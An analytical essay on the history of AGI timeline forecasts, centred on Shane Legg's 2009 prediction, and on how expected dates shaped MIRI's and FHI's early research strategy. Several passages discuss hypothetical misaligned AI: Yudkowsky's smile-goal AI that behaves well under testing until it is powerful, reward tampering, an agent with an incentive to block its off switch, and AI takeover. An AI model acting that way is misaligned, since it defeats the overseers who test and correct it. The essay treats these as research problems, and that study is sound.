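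Progress in language processing now allows a partial test of Cardie's 2013 estimate, which implied human-level ability in about 2093 if the pace stayed constant. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that AI systems speak about 150 languages and are far better at this than any person. That doesn't cover everything in Cardie's field, but most of the progress to human level took years instead of decades.

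### Why Legg expected AGI in about 2025

Legg made his early forecasts as an academic. His doctoral thesis on machine intelligence won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, and in 2009 he was at University College London's Gatsby Unit, which studies theoretical neuroscience and machine learning. He reasoned partly from hardware, as Moravec and Kurzweil had. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine of 2020 reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and no machine passed 10¹⁸ on the standard test until 2022.

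Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because researchers could search for algorithms faster and use less efficient ones when they found them. Bostrom's 1998 argument had mostly treated hardware as a target to reach, whereas Legg also saw it as a means of finding the software.

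His other main reason came from neuroscience. From what he had learned that year, the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It had layers that represented perception and action more and more abstractly, and a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Experts told him they already had a good idea of how the reward system worked. He argued that each such discovery ruled out many possible designs, so the search for a working one would get much shorter.

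Legg thought the cortex was the hard part, and he doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would help AGI much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would fill the gap within ten years, with deep belief networks or one of several other methods for learning layered models of the world.

The prospect worried him. He expected many groups to build brain-like designs and the most promising of them to get time on the largest supercomputers, where a program close to human level might suddenly become superintelligent. He didn't expect the people working on Friendly AI to be ready by then.

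Shulman, who had already objected that Legg's range was too narrow, pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who knew both AI and neuroscience, strongly rejected Legg's estimates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He thought cognitive science was unlikely to help AGI and found what he had read of it "shaky and speculative", though he admitted that he hadn't read much. This was a poor reply, because Legg dismissed Tenenbaum's field when such informed disagreement should have made him widen his range.

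In 2009 Legg criticized the Singularity Institute for betting on a single, provably safe design, and suggested an organization that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, according to One Cerebral's *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*. DeepMind combined neuroscience and machine learning, the two fields his forecast relied on.

### What did he actually predict?

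In 2009 Legg gave a mode of about 2025 for the arrival of AGI, a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011 he repeated the mode and mean and specified a log-normal distribution, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He gave no median, but we can calculate one if we assume a start date for the distribution.

*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* appeared on 7 December 2009, so January 2010 is a natural start date. The mode is then 15 years away and the mean 18. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(3σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. Setting this equal to 18/15 gives σ² ≈ 0.122 and σ ≈ 0.35. The median is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), or about 16.9 years. The table shows the results for this start date and for January 2012, with dates in decimal years (2026.9 is late 2026).

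| Assumed start | Median | 90% range with 5% at each end | Shortest 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 2026.9 | 2019.5 to 2040.1 | 2018.2 to 2037.5 |
| January 2012 | 2026.9 | 2020.1 to 2039.5 | 2018.8 to 2037.0 |

Legg's stated range ends about four years earlier than the usual kind of 90% range, which leaves 5% of the probability at each end. This may not be a mistake, because he called his range a "90% credibility region", which can also mean the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability. On that reading, his figures fit the log-normal curve closely.

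Legg was less consistent about the chance of a late arrival. In an interview for Kruel's series, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That left 10% for dates after 2050, whereas his 2009 curve left less than 1%. He may have become less certain, or the form of the question may have made him think harder about delays. Shulman's criticism applies much less to the interview answers.

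### How has the forecast held up?

In December 2025 Legg said he still gave a 50% chance to "minimal AGI" by 2028, and pointed to his 2009 blog. He said it hadn't arrived yet because AI systems were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job, and at some kinds of visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. The most likely year in his original forecast therefore ended without AGI by his own definition.

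By keeping the same date, Legg had in effect become more optimistic. His 2009 curve gave about a 63% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, but by January 2026, 43% of the curve's probability lay in years that had passed. Removing those years and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 to about 34%. To return to 50%, Legg needed evidence that AI was progressing faster than the old curve implied, and recent language models had provided plenty. His colleagues have similar expectations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, has narrowed his forecast to two or three years.

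Legg's reasons have held up unevenly. His forecast for computing was only slightly too fast. He was right that machine learning would soon produce powerful general models of the world, and that this wouldn't require neuroscientists' work on the cortex. But most of the methods he listed were not the ones that succeeded. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation and drew little on how the brain works. Reinforcement learning did become important, but engineers had been developing it for decades without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how the brain does it.

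He also expected AI to develop differently than it did. When Kruel asked him for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer what it learned between them. DeepMind became famous for programs that learned games, but the most general systems came from predicting text. His thesis was closer to this approach, since it included the idea of testing intelligence by having a machine fill in missing words. It also built on the work of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had shown in theory how to turn an ideal predictor into a general agent by adding search and rewards.

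In the 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at such a good estimate so early. Legg replied that he had formed it around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable. He reasoned that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

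This explanation fits what happened better than the one Legg published in 2009, which makes it slightly suspect, because people tend to remember best the reasons that turned out to be right. His 2009 post discusses neuroscience at length but doesn't mention the growth of training data, though he may well have had the data argument in mind all along.

### Were the late dates a mistake?

A median date around the middle of the century was reasonable in 2010. Researchers hadn't yet shown what neural networks could do, extrapolating from hardware had already disappointed people once, and Laplace's rule gave about 2065 without any knowledge of AI. Legg's confidence in an early date rested partly on neuroscience that turned out not to matter much. A careful reader at the time could have identified this as the weakest part of his argument and still been wrong about the date.

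People could have avoided giving AGI almost no chance of arriving in the 2020s, because none of the arguments for late dates ruled out early ones. Nobody knew how many insights were missing, past failures were compatible with success at any time, and a small acceleration would remove more than a century from Hanson's estimate. Expecting AGI too late is risky for anyone who wants to be ready for it, but many forecasters seem to have assumed that a later date was the more cautious answer. Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events), AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

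To judge how much credit Legg deserves, we can compare his 2009 curve with that of an imaginary forecaster in 2010 who has a median of 2050 and a much wider log-normal distribution (σ = 1). If AGI arrives between 2026 and 2030, Legg will have given that period a probability of about 30% and the other forecaster about 8%. That advantage of nearly four to one is respectable but modest for a single prediction, especially since we singled him out partly because his date now looks good. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2040 or later, Legg will have given that outcome about 5% and the other forecaster 61%, twelve times as much.

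## If AGI is decades away, what is worth doing now?

Someone who wanted to make AGI safe could study the problem directly, or could gain skills, raise money and recruit so that more people could study it later. In 2014 and 2015, researchers at FHI worked out how this choice should depend on when AGI arrives. A long wait favors building the field first and leaving most of the research until later. One reason to do some research immediately is that AGI might arrive early, when few people would be ready for it. Bostrom and others added that the research might itself take decades, so even a late arrival could leave little time.

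### Recruit first, research later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer and may then discover that she studied the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen her project with better information.

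Ord also gave four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- Self-improvement: a person who acquires skills or influence early has longer to use them, and the same is true of an organization that becomes more efficient.
- Growth: money can earn more money, and recruits can find more recruits. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
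- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that must come in order, just as builders must finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, so they didn't show that research had to begin decades ahead.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth are mostly reasons to do something other than research on a specific danger. Those other activities also produce money, influence and committed people, which remain useful if plans change. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. These were guesses, but they explain why he thought timing mattered so much.

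He made some exceptions because early research could show whether a danger was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, and help with fundraising, since a movement that stays too abstract for too long will struggle to survive. He valued such research mainly because it would help the movement grow or choose its direction.

Ord concluded from the median dates in Müller and Bostrom's poll that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But half of the probability fell before those dates, including a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, only eight years after he wrote.

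### How the date changes the best plan

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the best mix of recruitment and research depends on the date. Suppose that one person starts recruiting and everyone who joins recruits too, so that the group doubles every five years. If nothing limits its growth, it has 4 workers after ten years and 256 after forty. At some point the group must stop recruiting and do the research. If it recruits for t years and AGI arrives after T years, the amount of research in worker-years is

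2^(t/5) × (T − t)

The group does the most research in total if it stops recruiting when 5/ln 2, or about 7.2, years remain before AGI. Until then, another month of recruiting adds more research later than the group gives up that month. After that, it adds less. A group that expects AGI in ten years should therefore recruit for about 2.8 years, and one that expects it in forty should recruit for about 32.8. If AGI is less than 7.2 years away, the group shouldn't recruit at all.

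The table shows how much research each plan produces if the group sticks to it and AGI arrives on a different date.

| The group plans for AGI in | Worker-years if AGI arrives after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 11 | 25 | 55 |
| 20 years | 0 | 42 | 160 |
| 40 years | 0 | 0 | 679 |

If AGI takes forty years, the group that plans for forty years does more than twelve times as much research as the group that plans for ten. But if AGI arrives after twenty, the forty-year group has 16 members and has done no research. Someone who is unsure of the date would therefore do better to keep some people on research throughout, and accept slower growth, than to optimize only for the median.

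The result also depends on the growth rate, and slower growth makes early research more attractive. Doubling every five years means growing by about 15% a year. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism movement's past growth at 10 to 25% a year. At 10%, one person becomes 45 after forty years instead of 256, and the group should switch to research about 10.5 years before AGI arrives.

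### Haste, and whether to give now or later

Effective altruists had already been arguing about recruitment in more general terms. In 2012 Matt Wage made a strong case for it in *The haste consideration*, written for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. He compared two lives. In one, you do nothing altruistic for two years and then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the other, you spend those two years persuading one person to do so, someone at least as effective as you who would otherwise have done nothing, and then you stop. Your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done, so two years of recruitment can do as much good as the rest of your career.

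The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they are demanding, since a movement that doubles every two years has to grow by about 41% a year. The argument also doesn't specify when to stop recruiting. Your recruit could reason the same way and spend two years finding someone else, and if everyone did this, nobody would ever improve the world. A deadline solves this problem. With a doubling time of two years, the formula above implies switching to research about three years before AGI arrives.

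Nine years later, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in the movement seemed to believe Wage's argument anymore. He estimated that the movement grew more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. He argued that growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who are open to its ideas, so early outreach mostly makes it reach full size sooner. Individual recruiters also run out of good prospects, because their best friends are easier to persuade than friends of friends.

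Carey also found that recruits tended to keep their original priorities when the movement's leaders changed theirs. This weakens Ord's claim that supporters are a flexible resource, but perhaps not by much. The commenter AGB imagined a case where a year of recruiting produces two years of work on one cause, and a second cause then turns out to be ten times as valuable. If only a quarter of the recruits switch, their half a year of work on the better cause is worth five years on the original one. With these numbers, recruiting beats a year of direct work on the original cause as long as more than 5% switch.

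Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *How valuable is movement growth?* that it may be wiser to improve people's attitudes towards a movement than to make more people aware of it, since publicity can create hostility.

Donors face a similar choice between giving now and investing the money to give later. Ord expected ordinary investments to buy about twice as much labor after two or three decades. But a donation intended to make AGI safe is useless if AGI arrives first. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. Giving now and giving later then have the same expected value if the time the money takes to double equals the median wait for AGI. At a real return of 3%, money doubles in about 23 years. Investing therefore increases the gift's expected value by about 1% a year if the median wait is 35 years, but reduces it by about 4% a year if the median wait is ten years.

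On Ord's figures, with money doubling in 20 to 30 years and AGI 25 to 35 years away, the two effects nearly cancel. The decision then depends on whether the donor will know much better where to give later, and whether a group that needs money now can grow faster than the stock market. A donor who expected AGI in mid-century could reasonably have given right away or waited.

### Why prepare for an unlikely early date?

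Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives early, when 50 people are working on safety, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, when 5,000 are. Suppose also that an extra worker's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people working. Weighted by probability, that contribution is 0.1/50 = 0.002 in the early case and 0.9/5,000 = 0.00018 in the late case. The early case therefore adds about eleven times as much to the worker's expected contribution, even though it is one-ninth as likely.

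Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI developed this argument, and Ord added a note about it to his essay. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) derived the diminishing returns from our uncertainty about how hard a problem is. If we don't know the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten, the solution is about as likely to take 10 to 100 worker-years as 100 to 1,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, and the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to that total.

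He applied this to two cases: AGI within 20 years ("soon", S) and AGI in 20 to 70 years ("later", L). His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do. The relative value of extra work on the two cases is then

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total work that each case will receive. The second model assumes that work attracts more work and that both fields grow exponentially until AGI arrives. A 1% increase in all the work done so far then remains a 1% increase, so what matters is the work already done, h:

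v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI to estimate each ratio:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on the early case is about three times as valuable as work on the later case. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt deliberately built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither case was overwhelmingly more important, and that the results weakly supported doing more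 for the early one. But individual estimates varied so much that using a different person's numbers could reverse the result. The first model's answer ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to 153 with all the highest.

The probability estimates are surprisingly low compared with the polls. If we draw a straight line between Müller and Bostrom's 10% date of 2022 and their 50% date of 2040, the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is about 39%. That leaves about 51% between then and their 90% date of 2075. The ratio of the two is 0.76, more than three times the FHI median. Using this ratio raises the first model's result to about 11 and the second's to 2.3, so both favor the early case. Even the later dates from the most-cited authors give 6.4 and 1.3. In Cotton-Barratt's models, the polls therefore support preparing for early AGI, although people often cited them as evidence that AGI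 was far away.

The assumption about diminishing returns matters at least as much. With the numbers from the beginning of this argument, the results are:

| How an extra worker's contribution changes as the field grows | Value in the early case compared with the late case |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.11 |
| It falls with the square root of the number of workers | 1.1 |
| It falls in proportion to the number of workers | 11 |

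Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work". The assumption suits a problem of completely unknown difficulty. But if we have reason to think that safety requires a thousand people, the fifty-first may achieve almost nothing, which makes preparing for the early case much less attractive.

Growth can also reverse the answer. Suppose the early case is ten years away, the late case is forty, and the extra worker recruits as in the first illustration. This produces 4 workers in the early case, worth 4 × 0.002 = 0.008, and 256 in the late case, worth 256 × 0.00018 = 0.046. Recruitment is worth almost six times as much in the late case, unless the field would have reached 5,000 people anyway and has no room for more. The argument for preparing early is therefore strongest for someone whose best contribution is research.

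Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect the early case for fear of looking silly. Even if 1% is a sensible estimate of the chance of early AGI, the chance will probably seem in hindsight to have been close to zero, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. But he worried that if people prepared for early AGI too confidently and it didn't arrive, the public might stop listening to warnings about later AGI.

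Preventing an AI takeover may also do less good if AGI arrives early. Forethought compared a world where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one where this happens by 2035. It estimated that, if humanity avoided a takeover, the future would be 30 to 50% better in the 2035 case, largely because power would be less likely to end up with a handful of people. Leaving aside how likely each case is, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thought that experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly achieve the larger reduction in the 2027 case, whereas funders would do better to focus on the later date because large sums take time to spend well. It called the analysis rough, and the estimate of how good the future would be is especially speculative.

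Ord still supports preparing for AGI to arrive early, but he now worries that people working on AI risk may have gone too far. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gave AI a one in five chance of transforming the world within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. This calculation leaves out the extra value of direct work while few people are doing it, which Ord thought was sometimes the larger effect. Even so, he guessed that a project needing five to ten years would remain a person's best option about half the time.

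### What if the problem itself takes decades?

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a different reason to begin early. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 29*, he argued that a discovery is valuable because people have the answer sooner than they otherwise would. Many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait for better-equipped people or machines. AI safety is more urgent because the answer has to come before superintelligence. Bostrom's priorities were still close to Ord's. He favored strategic analysis and building a capable base of supporters, and listed technical safety research among other options that might be cost-effective.

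In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015), then a researcher at Arizona State University, complained that newspaper critics kept pointing to the limits of current AI and missed Bostrom's point that highly intelligent systems might be decades away and still be so hard to make safe that serious research should start now. For example, if AGI were forty years away and making it safe took thirty, researchers could wait ten years at most.

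This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the research needs many years rather than many people. A problem that takes 300 worker-years could occupy ten people for thirty years or a hundred people for three. If researchers can work in parallel, it makes sense to respond to a hard problem by recruiting first. Research has to start decades ahead only if it has great serial depth, meaning a long sequence of steps that each depend on the last. Ord trusted this part of his theory least, and Brundage did not estimate how long the necessary sequence might be.

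Others doubted that anyone could do useful work so early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated worse than people did. He said the danger might be hundreds of years away and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. Other skeptics compared such work to Alan Turing advising people to lock up their punch cards in 1945 to prevent computer hacking.

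This is a stronger form of Ord's nearsightedness argument, and Yudkowsky's early work, which he later called obsolete, supports it. But some problems don't depend much on the system's design. For any machine that learns from reward, tampering with the reward may be easier than earning it, and people could study this before they knew how the machine would be designed. Reinforcement learning did become important in later AI, so work on this problem remained relevant.

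A reader of *Superintelligence 29* found another weakness in Ng's comparison. Overpopulation on Mars would be obvious long before it became a crisis, but the point when safety research becomes practical may be hard to recognize and may come too late. The reader suggested that skeptics name in advance a test result or a change in expert forecasts that would persuade them to start. This was a fair request, because skeptics who name no such sign could keep postponing the work until AGI arrives.

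More recently, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that work humans could not complete for decades is worth doing even if AGI arrives sooner, because capable AI might take it up. The better people understand an unfinished line of research, the better they can direct AI to continue it. For safety research, however, people would have to trust the AI's work before they had solved the problem of making AI trustworthy.

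## How did expected dates shape early research on existential risk?

Most of the research that the Singularity Institute and FHI did between 2005 and 2016 would have made little sense if AGI had been five years away, but expected dates otherwise explain little of it. When the Singularity Institute explained its choices, it cited the people it could recruit, the problems they could work on, and what other groups were already doing. Its beliefs about how AI would behave influenced its research more than its timelines did.

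### Essays as a way to find researchers

As far as the record shows, Yudkowsky still expected AI soon when he decided to recruit researchers by writing about rationality. He mentioned the plan in April 2003, fifteen months after naming 2008 to 2015 as the most likely years for the Singularity. He wrote most of the essays between 2006 and 2009. By then he thought self-improving AI was one to ten decades away, which would give readers time to become researchers. The longer wait made the plan more sensible, but it probably wasn't his original reason.

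The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes LessWrong, which had more than 100,000 visitors a month, as a resource for finding supporters and talent. The institute hoped that Yudkowsky's planned books on rationality would reach some of the technical researchers it needed. After finishing them, he would "return to Friendly AI research", so the institute's leading theorist had evidently spent much of his time on recruitment. One of the plan's research tasks is to "estimate prospects for AGI development". The staff had their own opinions about the date, but the institute apparently set its priorities without an agreed forecast.

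The recruiting had some success. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people made serious applications to its research workshops in the second half of that year. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 attended a workshop. About half of the 23 were researchers who had had little or no contact with MIRI before. One participant, Nate Soares, had taught himself the necessary mathematics from MIRI's list of textbooks, and he became MIRI's director in 2015.

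In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would publish Yudkowsky's essays as a book partly because the people who had contributed most to its research had read them. This is weak evidence that the essays made anyone a better researcher, since people who hadn't read them were much less likely to have heard of MIRI.

MIRI (2013) announced that it was now doing only research, after handing over rationality training and the Singularity Summit to other organizations. Neither of its reasons for the change depended on when AGI would arrive. It doubted that more publicity would achieve much, and it thought that FHI and a new center at Cambridge could publicize the issue better because of their universities' prestige.

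### Mathematics instead of machine learning

MIRI concentrated on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list several, including:

- Decision theory: how an agent should choose, especially when others can predict its choice or when copies of it face the same choice.
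- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or refute. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself, and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail.
- Value specification: how to give a machine goals whose results people would still want if it pursued them very effectively.

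The problem that MIRI publicized most in 2013 was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose a program rewrites itself only if it can prove that the new version will act well, and the new version acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that an action is good. To approve the new version, the old one must accept that whatever T proves about the action is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every P would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The old version can avoid this by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor's, but then each new version must use a weaker system than the one before.

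In November 2012, four people at MIRI's first research workshop found a possible way around a related limit, Tarski's theorem that such a system can't define truth for its own statements. They replaced truth with probability, which lets a system describe its own beliefs almost exactly, though never with infinite precision.

MIRI's 2013 strategy gives three reasons for putting this mathematics ahead of research on strategy. Very few people could do useful strategic work, so money couldn't easily buy more of it. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side, which gave MIRI an advantage there. And mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's view of the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog.

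Strategic research, by contrast, relied on assumptions that other academics might reject, such as MIRI's example of "AI timelines agnosticism". This is the closest thing to a timeline belief in the document. The three reasons would apply equally well to AGI in 2030 or 2070, if there was time to finish the mathematics. The LessWrong post *So you want to save the world* is hardly more specific, since it links the same technical problems to superintelligence arriving "this century".

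In a conversation in October 2013 that MIRI (2014) transcribed, MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with three skeptics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky mentioned a time "30 years" away three times, once when he imagined an AGI project about to destroy the world. That would be 2043, close to the median of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's poll, though he was using a round number and not making a forecast.

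Nobody in the conversation argued that AGI was close. Amodei supposed that Google might need 10 or 20 years to match the human visual cortex. Both sides expected AGI to be fairly far off and still disagreed about what to study, so the expected date can't explain their disagreement.

Yudkowsky used timing to reject one research direction, which was to build an AI that answered questions and had no goals of its own. He thought this was perhaps possible but would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. When Amodei asked whether he meant that something else would happen first, Yudkowsky more or less agreed. This argument depends on the order in which people could build the machines, so it would not change if every date moved by twenty years.

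### What else could explain the agenda?

A belief in sudden takeoff explains much more of the early research on existential risk than expected dates do. Yudkowsky said he would be "much more optimistic" if he expected a series of gradually growing AI disasters, because civilization could learn from them. Instead, he expected a self-improving AI to become superintelligent before people had dealt with the problems that superintelligence would cause.

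Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile. It behaves well 10,000 times, but once it is powerful enough to create smiling faces directly, it no longer needs happy people. Earlier tests can't reveal this, because the AI didn't have that option at the time. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude goal would fail in obvious ways long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles, but the programmers would misunderstand which one it was pursuing.

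If he was right, researchers had to understand a system's design in advance to make it safe, which made mathematics attractive. The same reasoning applies to a sudden takeoff in any year.

Yudkowsky also distrusted systems whose workings people couldn't inspect. Some years earlier he had invented an example for Bostrom, in which a bank's neural network learns to reject loan applicants with typically black names even though the bank has forbidden it to consider race. He said something similar had since happened. Amodei thought the main disagreement was over how hard it would be to make AI transparent, and Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier to achieve.

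Yudkowsky objected mainly to opaque methods that controlled an AI's decisions or changes to its own code, and was content to put a well-understood statistical program for vision inside a Friendly AI. He also misjudged the field. When he suggested that neural networks were still around but had "lost", Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around", and that the deep belief networks Yudkowsky preferred were neural networks under a new name.

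This mistake makes it harder to separate beliefs about dates from beliefs about methods. Someone who thinks neural networks have failed has reason both to study something else and to expect AGI later. If Yudkowsky had believed in 2013 that neural networks would lead to AGI within fifteen years, he would have found it much harder to justify spending those years on foundations.

The people available to MIRI clearly affected which mathematical problems it chose. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that the Löbian obstacle might not be an obstacle to building AI at all, but he valued it because it was "crisp" enough for others to work on. He found it extremely difficult to produce such problems. Muehlhauser hoped that technical questions would attract exceptionally able people, who could then think about strategy too. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

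Lack of money affected the scale of MIRI's work more than its subject. In 2011 the institute planned to arrange lines of credit because it repeatedly had trouble meeting payroll. In 2013 it favored workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, over hiring, both because it wanted to find out cheaply how to produce good research and because it was short of money for new researchers. But MIRI could have afforded some machine learning research if it had wanted to do it. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto had trained the best-known image classifier of the period on two gaming graphics cards.

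### Was it research for the wrong kind of AI?

Critics had doubted the quality of the institute's research before it turned fully to mathematics. *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a 2011 question to the institute, claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality work. Yudkowsky had said that most of the knowledge needed for Friendly AI was a rigorous understanding of AGI. The writer argued that, if so, AI researchers should be able to recognize good work by the institute, and that they didn't.

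In 2013, Steinhardt objected that the classical theory of an agent that maximizes its expected utility was a bad framework for AI. He was much more interested in how a machine could learn what people want, and pointed to programs that inferred from an expert's driving which outcomes the driver preferred. Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems were hard, but solving them "now just seems kind of weird to me", he said. He thought people should wait until they had better AI to experiment on.

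Critics sometimes underrate MIRI's answer to the charge that it was studying the wrong kind of AI. Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", so MIRI's case didn't depend on the first AGI resembling its mathematics. MIRI believed that people couldn't add safety to such a system afterwards, and that somebody therefore had to design a different one from the beginning, as engineers do with autopilots.

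Yudkowsky also argued that researchers should understand the ideal solution before approximating it. He compared this to knowing how a theorem-proving program would work with infinite computing power before trying to build a practical one.

The defense fails if nobody builds the alternative, because a careful theory of a machine that never exists protects people only if parts of it apply to the machines they do build. MIRI's formal results have had little direct use in training large neural networks. But some of MIRI's questions did not depend on the machine's design. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky asked for an agent that pursues a goal, can rewrite itself, and still has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt at first expected known techniques to solve this. He agreed that it was hard after Yudkowsky explained that the agent must also not interfere with a person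 reaching for the off button, but he thought other problems had to come first.

Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about other researchers. When Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how to give an AI the right source of values, Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Less than four years later, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's probabilistic logic, were in a group that trained AI systems from human judgments of their behavior. This showed that people building ordinary AI would take an interest in the problem Yudkowsky had in mind, though it didn't solve it.

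MIRI moved a little towards its critics in 2016, when it added a second agenda on making advanced machine-learning systems safe, and it changed direction more thoroughly in 2017. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) still thought the mathematical program had been "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. That is a reasonable defense of the program as a contribution to theory, but it doesn't show that MIRI was right to do so little machine learning after Steinhardt had told its leaders how prominent neural networks had become.

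### The Oxford researchers spread their efforts

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) covered a much wider range of subjects. Its researchers studied human enhancement, brain emulation, nanotechnology and pandemics, and catastrophic risks were one of its four linked research programs in 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collected work by 25 experts on dangers ranging from natural disasters and nuclear war to totalitarianism and AGI. FHI's conference in July 2008 was similarly broad. On the last morning, Yudkowsky spoke about AI shortly before a talk on molecular manufacturing, according to FHI's program.

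Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report what the participants thought of these dangers. An informal questionnaire asked for the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
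| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

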